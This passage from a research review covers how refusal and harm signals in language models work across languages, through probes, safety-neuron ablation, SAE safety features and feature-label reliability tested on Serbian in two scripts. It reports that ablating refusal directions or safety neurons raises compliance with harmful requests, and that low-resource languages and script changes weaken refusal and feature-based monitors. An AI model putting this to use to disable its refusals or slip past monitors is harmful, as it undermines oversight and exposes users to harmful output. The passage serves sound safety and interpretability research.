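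Better translations are possible. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) used newer language models to translate 296 harmful requests into several languages. In four lower-resource languages, an automatic audit found that 93.6% to 100% of the translations kept the harmful intent, depending on the language. Translations of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would need a similar check.

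Balani and Panda also tested whether tokenization could explain the drop. They counted tokens per English word so that differences in how many words each language uses wouldn't distort the comparison. Resource level predicted the drop in AUC after controlling for translation quality (a partial correlation of 0.70 in Qwen). Adding token counts reduced this correlation to 0.28, and neither resource level nor token counts was then significant. The Hindi result is evidence against a simple tokenization explanation, because Qwen uses about as many tokens per English word in Hindi (5.3) as in Amharic (5.2), but the AUC fell by 0.07 in Hindi and 0.42 in Amharic. With nine languages and no control for typological distance, the study can't separate the three explanations.

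### A weak signal in the middle tiers and a lost one in the lowest

Ifebi and colleagues avoid one of these problems by training a separate probe in each language. Their benchmark, Minionese, pairs 385 harmful prompts with harmless versions of similar structure and length. For example, a request for a letter "inciting violence" becomes a request for one "encouraging peace". These pairs are harder to tell apart than harmful prompts and unrelated instructions, but easier than the prompts in XSTest because the harmless versions drop the dangerous words. The benchmark covers 18 languages in four resource tiers, and the team tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

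In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the probes' AUCs were at least 0.85 from the early layers onward, even where the models often complied with harmful requests. Swahili shows the same pattern as the invented example. Its silhouette scores were well below those of the other languages in its tier, and Qwen and Aya complied with about 95% of the requests. Ifebi and colleagues call this subthreshold activation: the harm signal exists but is too weak along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

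In the fourth tier (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese), by contrast, the models seem to lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, so changing a threshold would not be enough. AUCs for Yoruba and Zulu fell toward 0.5 in the late layers, and silhouette scores for Guaraní were near or below zero throughout the network. Aziz and colleagues found a readable signal in Yoruba, but they measured it in a middle layer and with easier harmless prompts, so both results can be right.

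The probe directions in other languages were at least 40 degrees from the English ones, and close to 90 degrees in the lowest tier. Without a comparison between two samples of English prompts, we can't tell how much of the angle is noise. Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal in Aya (r = −0.79) and Llama (r = −0.68), but a stronger one in Qwen (r = 0.53), so refusal doesn't simply follow the strength of the harm signal. Changing the script of a prompt also changed how often models complied, and whether compliance rose or fell depended largely on the script the language normally uses.

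The dispute is partly about wording. Aziz and colleagues count a harmful prompt that scores 3 in Swahili and 7 in English as "represented", while Wang and colleagues would call the separation weak. But languages do differ in whether any threshold could separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Such a threshold seems to exist for Swahili when the harmless prompts are ordinary, but not for Guaraní. Amharic could fall into either group, depending on the model and on how closely the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. The phrase "action failures, not representation failures" fits many cases but is too strong for low-resource languages as a whole.

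### Literal translations and local wording

Translated prompts may not resemble what people actually write, which is why Oppong and colleagues used both literal and locally adapted versions of each harmful prompt in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. To measure how much of the English signal survived, they compared the harmful-minus-harmless difference in each language, **r**(lang), with the English one, **r**(en):

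retained share = (**r**(lang) · **r**(en)) / (**r**(en) · **r**(en)).

A value of 100% means that harmful prompts in the other language move as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Swahili in Llama retained 27.3% with literal translations and 27.7% with adapted ones. The other 11 combinations of language and model retained less than 9%, and several were negative. Local wording made little difference to this measure.

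Rare refusals can produce the low values, as with the Bashkir direction, but the choice of harmless prompts could also lower the retained share, even if the model represents harm identically in both languages. The English harmless prompts came from a prompt-safety dataset and the Twi ones from a collection of translated text, so the subtraction also includes any other differences between those collections.

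The comparison between literal and adapted prompts has a different flaw. Within each language, the direction from the literal prompts and the direction from the adapted prompts had cosines between 0.95 and 0.996, which Oppong and colleagues interpret as closeness in meaning. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, which pushes the cosine toward 1 whenever that average is far from both sets of harmful prompts. Some adaptations were also slight. In one Swahili question about opening a fake bank account, the only change was a more colloquial word for "fake".

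Oppong and colleagues believe the models understand these prompts but fail to connect them to refusal. Their main example is a Swahili answer in which Mistral offered to find a buyer for stolen goods. The paper's text says the model clearly understood the request, but the note under the example says its understanding was limited. In another case, Qwen answered a Twi prompt in French and guessed that the language was Wolof. In some of these cases, the model probably didn't know what the user wanted, which is different from failing to recognize harm or failing to act on it.

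IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and three regional languages, is a better test of local content. Native speakers wrote or edited its prompts, which include harms specific to Indonesia, such as religious tensions and regional separatism. Aziz and colleagues applied their classifier and steering method to it. On 1,316 prompts about regional sensitivities, the classifier missed 2% to 3% of the harmful requests. But after the method flagged a prompt and added the harmfulness direction, Qwen still answered 39% of these requests, Llama 50% and Gemma 8%. On the whole benchmark, Qwen answered 28% and Llama 38%.

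The low miss rates are limited evidence that the classifier recognizes harm, because IndoSafety has no matching harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues used translated general instructions as the harmless examples, so a classifier that flagged every mention of Indonesian religion or politics would have done just as well.

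## Safety neurons and safety features shared between languages

Two languages can share a refusal direction even if different parts of the model write it into the residual stream for each language. Some researchers have therefore tried to identify the individual neurons behind refusal in each language, and others have used SAE features. Both approaches produce a list for each language. The overlap between the lists is easy to count, but it depends on how the researchers choose what to include.

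### From paired prompts to a list of neurons

A safety neuron is one that activates differently on harmful and harmless prompts and whose removal weakens refusal. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), an early study, tested candidate neurons by copying their activations from a safety-trained model into a less trained version while that version generated its answer. Multilingual studies usually compare prompts within a single model instead.

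Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for safety neurons in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali. They measured how much switching off a neuron changed the model's output. In each layer, they kept the 3% of neurons with the largest effect on 802 jailbreak prompts, then dropped those also in the top 3% on 1,000 benign prompts.

Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, compared activations on parallel safe and unsafe prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali. Let Δ be a neuron's average activation on unsafe prompts minus its average on safe ones, and let ρ be its typical variation within each set. Then

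score = z(Δ/ρ) + z(Δ),

where z puts neurons from the same part of a layer on a common scale. The first term rewards a reliable difference and the second a large one. A neuron with Δ = 2 and ρ = 0.5 has a ratio of 4. One with Δ = 4 and ρ = 8 has a larger difference but a ratio of only 0.5. The 5,000 highest-scoring neurons, out of roughly 900,000, form the list for that language.

The two papers share authors but define "neuron" differently. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean a row or column of an attention weight matrix, while Xie and colleagues use it to mean one output of a matrix inside the MLP. Their lists of neurons therefore can't be compared directly, even for the same model.

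Zhang and colleagues report that languages with fewer safety neurons are less safe, but their overlap figures suggest the opposite. If the jailbreak and benign lists each hold 3% of the neurons, as the definition requires, a smaller overlap between them leaves more safety neurons. The overlap averages 94.7% in English and 91.0% in Bengali. That leaves 5.3% and 9.0% of the list as safety neurons, so Bengali would have about 70% more of them than English.

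### Shared with English, or shared by all

Zhang and colleagues call a neuron shared if it is on both the English list and the other language's list. Xie and colleagues require it to be on all six lists and call the resulting set the safety kernel.

Suppose the safety neurons are {1, 2, 3, 4} in English, {3, 4, 5, 6} in Korean, and {4, 5, 6, 7} in Thai. Comparing each language with English gives {3, 4} for Korean and {4} for Thai, but misses neurons 5 and 6, which Korean and Thai share. Intersecting all three sets gives only {4}, so it misses them too. Xie and colleagues' method treats the six languages alike, and they present it as free of an English anchor, but it still counts only neurons that are in the English set.

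Their sensitivity test suggests how much this matters. When they left out one language at a time, the kernel grew by between 4.0% (Italian) and 17.6% (Bengali). The growth from leaving out English must lie in that range, so few neurons are shared by the other five languages and missing only from English. The test doesn't count neurons shared by just two or three languages, such as 5 and 6 in the example.

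The kernel has about 1,050 neurons in Qwen3 8B (21% of each language's list) and 1,360 in Llama 3.1 8B (27%). Six random lists of this size would almost never have even one neuron in common, so the overlap isn't due to chance. Some of it may still come from the prompts, which are translations of one another. A neuron that responds to any mention of weapons could make every list without having a role in refusal.

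### What happens when the neurons are switched off

Both teams therefore switched off the neurons and measured how often the models fulfilled harmful requests from MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the change in this compliance rate, in percentage points.

| Study and model | Each language's own list | Shared neurons | Random neurons, as many as the shared ones |
|---|---|---|---|
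| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | +32.6 | +11.9 | +1.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | +36.0 | +5.7 | +1.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | +60.4 | +52.7 | +1.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | +49.9 | +45.1 | −2.3 |

The kernel contains about a quarter of the neurons in the full lists but accounts for almost 90% of their effect. This is good evidence that some components support refusal in all six languages.

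The results from *Who Transfers Safety?* are much weaker. Switching off the shared neurons has about a third of the effect of switching off the full lists in Qwen and a sixth in Llama, although Zhang and colleagues call the effects comparable. The comparison is slightly uneven because only the average for the full lists includes English. They also conclude that the other languages have no defenses of their own and rely strictly on neurons shared with English, but then switching off the shared neurons should do nearly as much damage as switching off the whole list. Sharing may be greater in the MLPs than in attention, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

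Averages also hide a lot of noise in individual languages. In Llama, switching off random neurons as a control for the full lists lowered compliance in Bengali from 65.7% to 46.0% and raised it in Korean from 30.5% to 41.0%. Xie and colleagues report the kernel's effect only as an average over the six languages, so it could be much smaller in Bengali than in English. Llama already complied with two thirds of the Bengali requests, which leaves less room for an effect.

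Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, point out two problems with this kind of test. Setting a neuron to zero can put the model in a state it never normally enters, which may change its behavior for reasons unrelated to safety. A single search also misses backup neurons, which can take over when others are off. In models that process images and text, they instead set each neuron to its average value on safe prompts, compared its effect with that of 300 control neurons, and repeated the search after silencing the neurons already found. They identified 48 to 130 neurons per model for text, and ablating them reduced refusal by 9 to 33 points. Many of the thousand or more neurons in a safety kernel may therefore contribute little.

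Xie and colleagues also tried strengthening the kernel. They recorded its average activations during English and Chinese refusals, then added them while the model processed other languages. Compliance fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma 2 9B. This suggests that the neurons carry a similar signal in different languages, although the main results don't show whether the models also refused harmless requests more often.

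Both teams then trained models to refuse by changing only the selected neurons. This is weaker evidence of sharing because training almost any neurons helps. In Llama, Zhang and colleagues reduced average compliance from 31.5% to 2.2% by training the English safety neurons, but training the same number of random neurons reduced it to 13.1%. Xie and colleagues reduced compliance in Llama to 5.3% by training the kernel, and training as many neurons chosen from English alone was nearly as effective, reducing it to 6.8%.

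### Do similar languages share more neurons?

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared safety neurons across ten languages, using harmful requests that combine text and images. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the safety neurons identified in French, Spanish and German overlapped by about 55% to 60%, while those identified in Chinese overlapped with those in Indo-European languages by only 30% to 40%. Neurons identified in German also improved safety in French and Spanish more than neurons identified in Chinese did.

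This fits the idea that typological distance limits sharing, but German is also closer to French and Spanish in script, vocabulary and ancestry. Two source languages and two target languages are too few to separate these factors. The choice of neurons may also not matter much. When Shi and colleagues trained each language's own safety neurons, compliance with image-based requests fell from 30.7% to 6.2%, but training random neurons in the same layers reduced it to 7.7%. To find the safety neurons, they told the model that the input was harmful and that it must refuse, so some of these neurons may reflect obeying that instruction rather than recognizing harm.

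*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) found a pattern that fits resource level better. The paper compared lists of safety neurons for pairs of languages using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. High-resource languages overlapped more with one another, while low-resource languages overlapped less with every other language, including one another. Amplifying English safety neurons made the model safer in several languages, but by very different amounts. The paper attributes the differences to how much each language's list overlaps with the English one.

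### Features that predict a harmful answer

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, used SAE features instead of neurons. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. Their prompts were potentially harmful questions about technology, machine-translated from English. Three language models judged each answer harmful or harmless by majority vote. The study therefore compares questions the model answered harmfully with questions it handled safely, and this difference is closer to refusal than to recognizing harm.

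Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about whether the answer will be harmful. If 50 of 100 answers are harmful, a feature that is active before 45 of the harmful answers and 5 of the harmless ones has a mutual information of 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. A feature that is active before 25 of each has 0. A feature active mainly before harmless answers can score just as high as one active mainly before harmful answers, so they added a sign to show which kind of answer goes with higher activation. For each language, they kept the five strongest "harm" features and the five strongest "harmless" features at each layer.

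The name "harmless" is partly misleading because the judges were told to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. A "harmless" feature could therefore indicate incoherent output rather than refusal, especially in a language the model handles badly.

Harm features and harmless features were both most informative in the late layers. The harm features peaked at an earlier layer in five of the eight languages in Llama and six in Qwen, but in only three in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the order depends on the model. In Gemma, though, the two peaks are only one or two layers apart in German, English and Hindi, so small changes in the data could reverse their order. Vietnamese is the only language in which harmless features peak first in all three models. Upadhyaya and Sikdar suggest that this reflects something specific to Vietnamese, but if each model's results were shuffled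 randomly among the languages, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one language showing this pattern.

### No shared features, yet similar directions

Two languages can have no safety features in common even if the model treats them alike. Suppose the Arabic harm feature has direction (1, 0) and the Russian one has direction (0.8, 0.6). They are different features, so the Jaccard index is 0, but the cosine between their directions is 0.8. Later layers would receive a similar signal from both.

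Upadhyaya and Sikdar therefore also found each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other set, then averaged these values. In Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most in the middle layers, before the safety signals peaked. This agrees with other evidence that middle layers are shared and late layers are more language-specific. In Qwen, sharing kept increasing into the late layers. It was strongest among Arabic, Indonesian, Russian, Vietnamese and Chinese, which belong to five language families, so neither ancestry nor grammar obviously explains it.

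English had the least in common with the other languages in all three models. In the late layers of Llama, its highest cosine similarity with any of them was 0.091. This seems to contradict Liang and colleagues, who found that English overlaps relatively well with several languages. The SAEs may explain the difference, because Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained those for Llama and Qwen largely on the Pile, which is mostly English. An SAE trained on a lot of English may learn many specialized features for it and only a few general ones for everything else. English would then look isolated even if the model processes it the same way as other languages. A separate question is whether anyone can reliably interpret such features outside English.

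Using only five features per set makes all these comparisons coarse. At a single layer, the Jaccard index can take only six values: 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67 and 1. Replacing one feature can move it from 0 to 0.11. The SAEs contain between about 16,000 and 115,000 features, so the sixth most informative feature may be almost as informative as the fifth. Upadhyaya and Sikdar acknowledge that the patterns could change with larger sets. Gemma's SAEs also differ from the other two models' in design and size, and other researchers trained them on the base version of Gemma. Some of the apparent differences between models may therefore come from the SAEs.

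### Changing safety can change the language

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that many of the features that influence a model's output language are also in the middle to late layers. According to *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), removing a language direction at layer 24 of Qwen3.5 2B cut the share of Chinese characters in the output from 89% to 18%, while removing it in earlier layers had little effect.

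An intervention on safety in the late layers can therefore affect language by accident. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call the overlap between the two "entanglement" and measure it by the cosine between a language's safety features and the features that identify that language. When they ablated five harm features during the first 100 tokens of answers to Hindi questions, harmful answers became less common in every model:

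| Model | Cosine between harm and language features | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Fully fluent answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.518 | 27.2% | 8.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.541 | 50.9% | 19.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.041 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi, while Gemma still answered mostly in Hindi. Since the judges counted incoherent text as safe, incoherent answers may account for some of the improvement in Llama and Qwen.

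Upadhyaya and Sikdar got the clearest language switch when they removed the Vietnamese harmless features at layer 19 and replaced the Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones. In Qwen, where the two languages' features were very similar (cosine 0.81), the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, and in one example the model refused a Vietnamese request in Chinese. The share fell by 5 points in Gemma and by less than 1 in Llama, where the features were much less similar.

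They then repeated the swap in Qwen with safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features. The output stayed almost entirely in Vietnamese, but harmful answers fell by 2.4 points instead of 4.0. This is the best evidence that the overlap with language features caused the switch in language.

The swap also made harmful answers less common in all three models, although removing harmless features and inserting harm features should have made them more common. In Qwen, the switch to Chinese may have brought Chinese refusals with it, but Llama kept writing in Vietnamese and its rate of harmful answers still fell by 6.3 points. The features may not do what their names suggest, or disturbing layer 19 may itself make harmful answers less likely. Swapping in random features would help distinguish these explanations.

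Wang and colleagues translated every answer into English before grading it, so their compliance rates after removing the refusal direction don't show whether the models still answered in the user's language.

### Same components, similar directions or similar effects

"Shared" can mean that two languages use the same components, that their safety signals point in similar directions, or that the same intervention has similar effects in both. The evidence best supports similar effects, since removing either the refusal direction or the safety kernel weakens refusal in many languages. The kernel experiments also support the strongest meaning, that languages use the same components, for a core of MLP neurons.

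That core may not be the whole mechanism. Different neurons can write similar directions, and later layers respond to the sum of their outputs. An intervention on that sum can therefore work in two languages even if partly different neurons produce it in each. Zhang and colleagues propose that the neurons differ because of tokenization, word structure and syntax, but they didn't test this.

A lack of shared SAE features is weaker evidence that languages rely on separate components than a lack of shared neurons. Neurons are part of the model, while SAE features belong to a separate network that researchers train to describe the model. An Arabic feature and a Russian feature could therefore describe the same mechanism.

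A lack of overlap between lists of neurons also needs a causal test, because a neuron ranked 5,001st is left off the list but may still matter. Researchers could switch off the neurons that are on the Korean list but not the Thai one, then test the model in Thai. If it refuses as often as before, those neurons are specific to Korean, or at least not needed in Thai. If it refuses less often, the two languages share more than the lists show. This test would be most useful in languages such as Yoruba and Amharic, which none of these studies includes, but the model would first have to refuse often enough in them for a drop to be visible.

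## Feature labels tested on Serbian in two scripts

Upadhyaya and Sikdar chose safety features by their statistics, so they didn't need to know what each one represents. An auditor usually starts with a concept, such as deception, and searches a public directory for a feature with that label. These labels are often based on mostly English text, so the auditor needs to check whether the feature also responds to deception in other languages.

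### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, a language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and summarizes what they have in common, as *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes. There are far too many features to label by hand. The SAEs for Gemma 3 27B used below have 16,384 features at each of 62 layers, about a million in total.

Labels can also affect how developers train a model. The Qwen Team had a language model rate feature labels for their relevance to safety, then looked for relevant features that the existing training examples never activated. They generated new examples from those features' labels. If a label describes a feature badly, this process can miss the feature or produce the wrong examples for it.

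To score a label, researchers give it to another language model, which predicts whether the feature is active on new texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, the median accuracy was about 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Average recall was 0.64, so the predictions missed about a third of the cases in which a feature was active.

A label can score well without specifying the languages on which its feature fires. Two features in that study fire mainly on English. One label describes conversational fragments and the other describes elements of formal writing, such as dates and proper nouns, but neither mentions English. An auditor would reasonably expect both features to fire on French text too.

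The labeling method makes such omissions likely. Suppose the labeler reads the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly, drawn from a corpus that is 0.2% Serbian, roughly Serbian's share of web pages. Even if the feature fires equally strongly in every language, the chance that at least one of the 20 texts is Serbian is 1 − 0.998²⁰ ≈ 4%. The labeler therefore usually couldn't tell from these texts whether the feature fires in Serbian.

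### One language, two alphabets

Comparing English with another language changes the words, the grammar and often the script at the same time. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separates script from the rest by using Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A program can convert Cyrillic text to Latin exactly:

- Они нису прочитали ту књигу.
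- Oni nisu pročitali tu knjigu.

Both sentences mean "They did not read that book" and use the same words in the same order. If a feature fires on only one of them, meaning and grammar cannot explain the difference.

Karne's dataset has 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases, and native speakers checked the results. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases and 91% of the Russian ones unchanged, but corrected 29% of the Serbian ones, usually changing only a few words. Karne then ran every version through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token.

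### Counting shared features

Karne compared these sets using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both sets. If one text activates 15 features, another activates 13, and they share 8, there are 15 + 13 − 8 = 20 distinct features and the index is 8/20 = 0.40. The table gives the average over all layers.

| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
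|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text activates about 22 features on average. Two texts with 22 features each share about 12 of them if their overlap is 0.39, and about 5 if it is 0.13. Many features therefore respond to something that stays the same when the language, script and wording change. This overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which fits the other evidence that languages share most in the middle of the network.

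The figure of 0.50 for a change of language is probably higher than it would be for less closely related languages, because Serbian and Russian are both Slavic. The small effect of script may not hold in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48, and the overlap between English sentences and their paraphrases stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so script may matter as much as wording in that model.

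### Romanized Hindi and Chinese

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found a much larger effect of script. They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters and identified the features associated with each version. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between features for the original and romanized versions was typically below 0.3, and the romanized versions shared almost no features with English. The separation persisted in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanized text much better, so poor comprehension doesn't fully explain it.

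Verma and colleagues considered only features that fire mostly in particular languages, while Karne counted every active feature. Language-specific features are rare. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found 540 features specific to a single language among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature that identifies Hindi may depend on the Hindi script even if a feature for musical instruments does not.

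Romanization also makes text less natural. People write Hindi in Latin letters, but usually not the way a transliteration program does, whereas both Serbian scripts are in ordinary use. Serbian therefore isolates the effect of script better, but it may underestimate the effect of an unfamiliar script.

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words within sentences, which changed the language-associated features much less. Overlaps were often above 0.7 in languages with distinctive scripts. But a model can recognize Japanese or Thai from the characters alone, so this is weak evidence about whether safety features still work when word order is unfamiliar. Verma and colleagues suggest that script-specific processing could explain why changing a prompt's script sometimes changes a model's safety behavior. This is plausible where safety features are entangled with language identity, but they didn't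 test refusal.

### Features that don't fire in Serbian

To test individual features, Karne selected ones that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content. One feature labeled "musical instruments" fired on a sentence about how to move a bow in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. This counts as a miss for Cyrillic. The miss rate is the share of feature–sentence pairs in which the feature does not fire on the version being tested:

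| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the miss rate averages 30.1% across the two Serbian scripts, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The miss rate for Cyrillic is 1.35 times that for Latin at this layer (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), but the two are almost equal at layer 16. The difference in label reliability between the scripts therefore depends on the layer.

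The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect of language. Every feature had to fire on the English original to be included, and a paraphrase keeps many of the names and other words that may have triggered it. The Serbian versions lack this advantage. Russian was also used in the selection, so the twofold difference between Serbian and Russian could be too large as well. Selecting features that fire in English and Serbian, then testing them in Russian, would show how much this matters. The comparison between the Serbian scripts is more reliable, because no Serbian text was used to select features, and the two languages used were English, which is written in the Latin alphabet, and Russian, which is written in Cyrillic.

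Karne repeated the test on two smaller models. Using Gemini's labels for all three models, the average Serbian miss rate in the deepest layer tested was 53.8% in Gemma 3 1B, 32.6% in the 12B model and 26.3% in the 27B model. The ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses was 1.18, 1.33 and 1.36 respectively, so it did not shrink with model size. Larger models seem to represent Serbian more consistently but not to represent its two scripts more similarly. The Llama test covered only overlap, so it doesn't show whether miss rates follow the same pattern outside the Gemma family.

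### Token counts and training share

Gemma's tokenizer uses 2.26 tokens per word for Serbian Cyrillic and 1.98 for Serbian Latin. If the extra tokens caused the difference between the scripts, sentences whose Cyrillic and Latin versions differ more in token count should share fewer features. They do, but the correlation is very weak (r = −0.17), and the difference in token count explains only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Tokenization also doesn't fit well with the gap in miss rates, which appears only after layer 16. Harrasse and colleagues found that models put split words back together in the first few layers.

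Token counts are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But Karne ran this correlation on overlap averaged over all layers, not on miss rates, so the evidence is indirect. The correlation also doesn't account for where the tokenizer splits words, which made a difference in Turkish and Amharic.

The amount of training text fits the results better. English makes up about 40% to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, Russian 6% to 7%, and Serbian 0.2% to 0.27%. A 2016 estimate puts the split between Latin and Cyrillic in Serbian at about 70 to 30. Serbian Latin would then make up roughly 0.14% to 0.19% of pages, above the usual cut-off for a low-resource language, and Serbian Cyrillic 0.06% to 0.08%, below it. The miss rates, averaged over layers, rise as the share of pages falls: 10.1% for English, 15.3% for Russian, 22.2% for Serbian Latin and 26.1% for Serbian Cyrillic.

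The difference in exposure between the scripts may be larger than the difference in these shares, because Croatian and Bosnian are very close to Serbian and mostly use Latin letters. Still, four versions are too few to establish a cause, and web shares are only a rough guide to Gemma's training data. Grammar can't explain the difference between the scripts, but it could cause failures in other languages. Serbian and Russian have similar grammar, so this study is a weak test of typological distance.

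### Missing a label, a token or a meaning

A miss can occur on a sentence that doesn't contain the concept named in the feature's label. Karne checked 60 misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the texts that activated the feature most strongly, but the missed sentence contained the labeled concept in only 58%. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" fired in English and Russian on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' unclear demands. An auditor who read that label would not have expected the feature to fire on that sentence in any language.

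Correcting the miss rates for this would require the same check on pairs where the feature fired, which Karne did not do. The script ratios also stay much the same if features with non-content labels are included. The results are therefore stronger evidence of features responding unevenly to the same content than of badly written labels. Even a carefully written label would mislead an auditor if it named a concept but omitted where the feature responds to it.

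Reading only the last token may also make features look less reliable than they are. The "musical instruments" feature could fire on the Serbian word for "bow" and be inactive by the end of the sentence, in which case a monitor that reads every token would detect the activation. Karne tried other ways of combining tokens for the overlap measure, but not for the miss rates.

A related feature could also fire in place of the expected one, such as a general sports feature instead of one for Olympic athletes. The model might then process the sentence correctly, but an auditor watching only the Olympic feature would miss the sentence.

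A feature that fires in several languages may not have the same effect in each. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. In each model, 22 features recurred across four combinations of prompt, source and target language. The team doubled or removed each feature's activation and measured translation quality. Only one feature per model consistently improved translations when doubled and made them worse when removed.

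This test is strict, because a feature can affect the output and still fail. Removing another Gemma 3 feature lowered the quality score by 10 to 20 points in all four settings, but doubling it also lowered the score, so it didn't qualify. Still, some features found with English-based tools have the same effect in other languages. The successful Gemma 2 feature worked in all 23 settings that Nguyen and colleagues tried, including ones without any English, even though its SAE was trained mostly on English text.

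### Toxicity features found in English

Karne warns that a feature labeled "deception" might miss deception in Serbian, but the study didn't test a safety concept directly. The closest evidence concerns toxic language.

The Qwen Team looked for toxicity features in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B using texts in 13 languages, half of them toxic. They ranked each feature by

Δ = share of toxic texts on which it fires − share of clean texts on which it fires.

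A feature that fires on 70% of toxic texts and 5% of clean ones has Δ = 0.65. The detector uses up to ten of the highest-ranked features and flags a text if any of them fires on any token. In English, its F1 score was above 0.90 in both models. Because half the texts are toxic, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67.

The English features also worked well in several European languages, including Russian and French. They worked less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. They transferred better in the larger model. The Qwen Team attribute the pattern to linguistic distance, but scarce training text could explain the Amharic result just as well.

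A lack of data is a less likely explanation for the Chinese result, because Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is Chinese and its models were presumably trained on a great deal of Chinese text. Script, grammar or the kinds of insults in each dataset could be responsible. The toxic texts are not translations of one another, so the experiment can't separate these causes the way the Serbian study separates script from meaning.

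*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained toxicity classifiers on SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. In languages such as Spanish and Russian, classifiers trained on English had F1 scores 15% to 20% lower than classifiers trained on those languages, so the features contained useful information about toxicity that training on English did not fully use. Translating the texts into English first did not do better than training on the original language.

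Both teams chose features by checking which ones were informative on labeled examples of toxic text, rather than by the features' own labels. Their results therefore don't show how well an auditor would do by searching a feature directory for "toxicity", but they do show that an auditor with some examples in the target language can look for features that work better in that language.

### Training the autoencoder on more languages

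Karne proposes that labelers read strong examples from several languages, or that directories flag features that respond inconsistently to translations. Neither remedy has been tested yet. Changing the SAE itself might also help, since one trained mostly on English may have few features suited to other languages.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tested how training SAEs on multilingual text affects their use in controlling a model's output language. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on the same amount of text divided equally among 21 languages. They then used the SAE features to steer each model from one output language to another.

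In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries than the English SAEs. In Llama, the gains were smaller, and control of the output language was about the same. An existing set of Llama SAEs barely worked for this kind of steering at any layer. Their features separated languages less clearly than the model's own activations did, so these SAEs had lost information present in the model. Some apparent failures of a model's features outside English may therefore be failures of the SAE.

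*Multilingual Steering by Design* did not test feature labels or safety features, and Serbian was not among its 21 languages. Multilingual training might produce features that respond more evenly across languages, but it wouldn't by itself fix the labels. If the labeler is still given only the texts that activate a feature most strongly, from a mostly English corpus, those texts will rarely show how the feature behaves in Serbian.

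## English-built monitors: the assistant persona and lie detection

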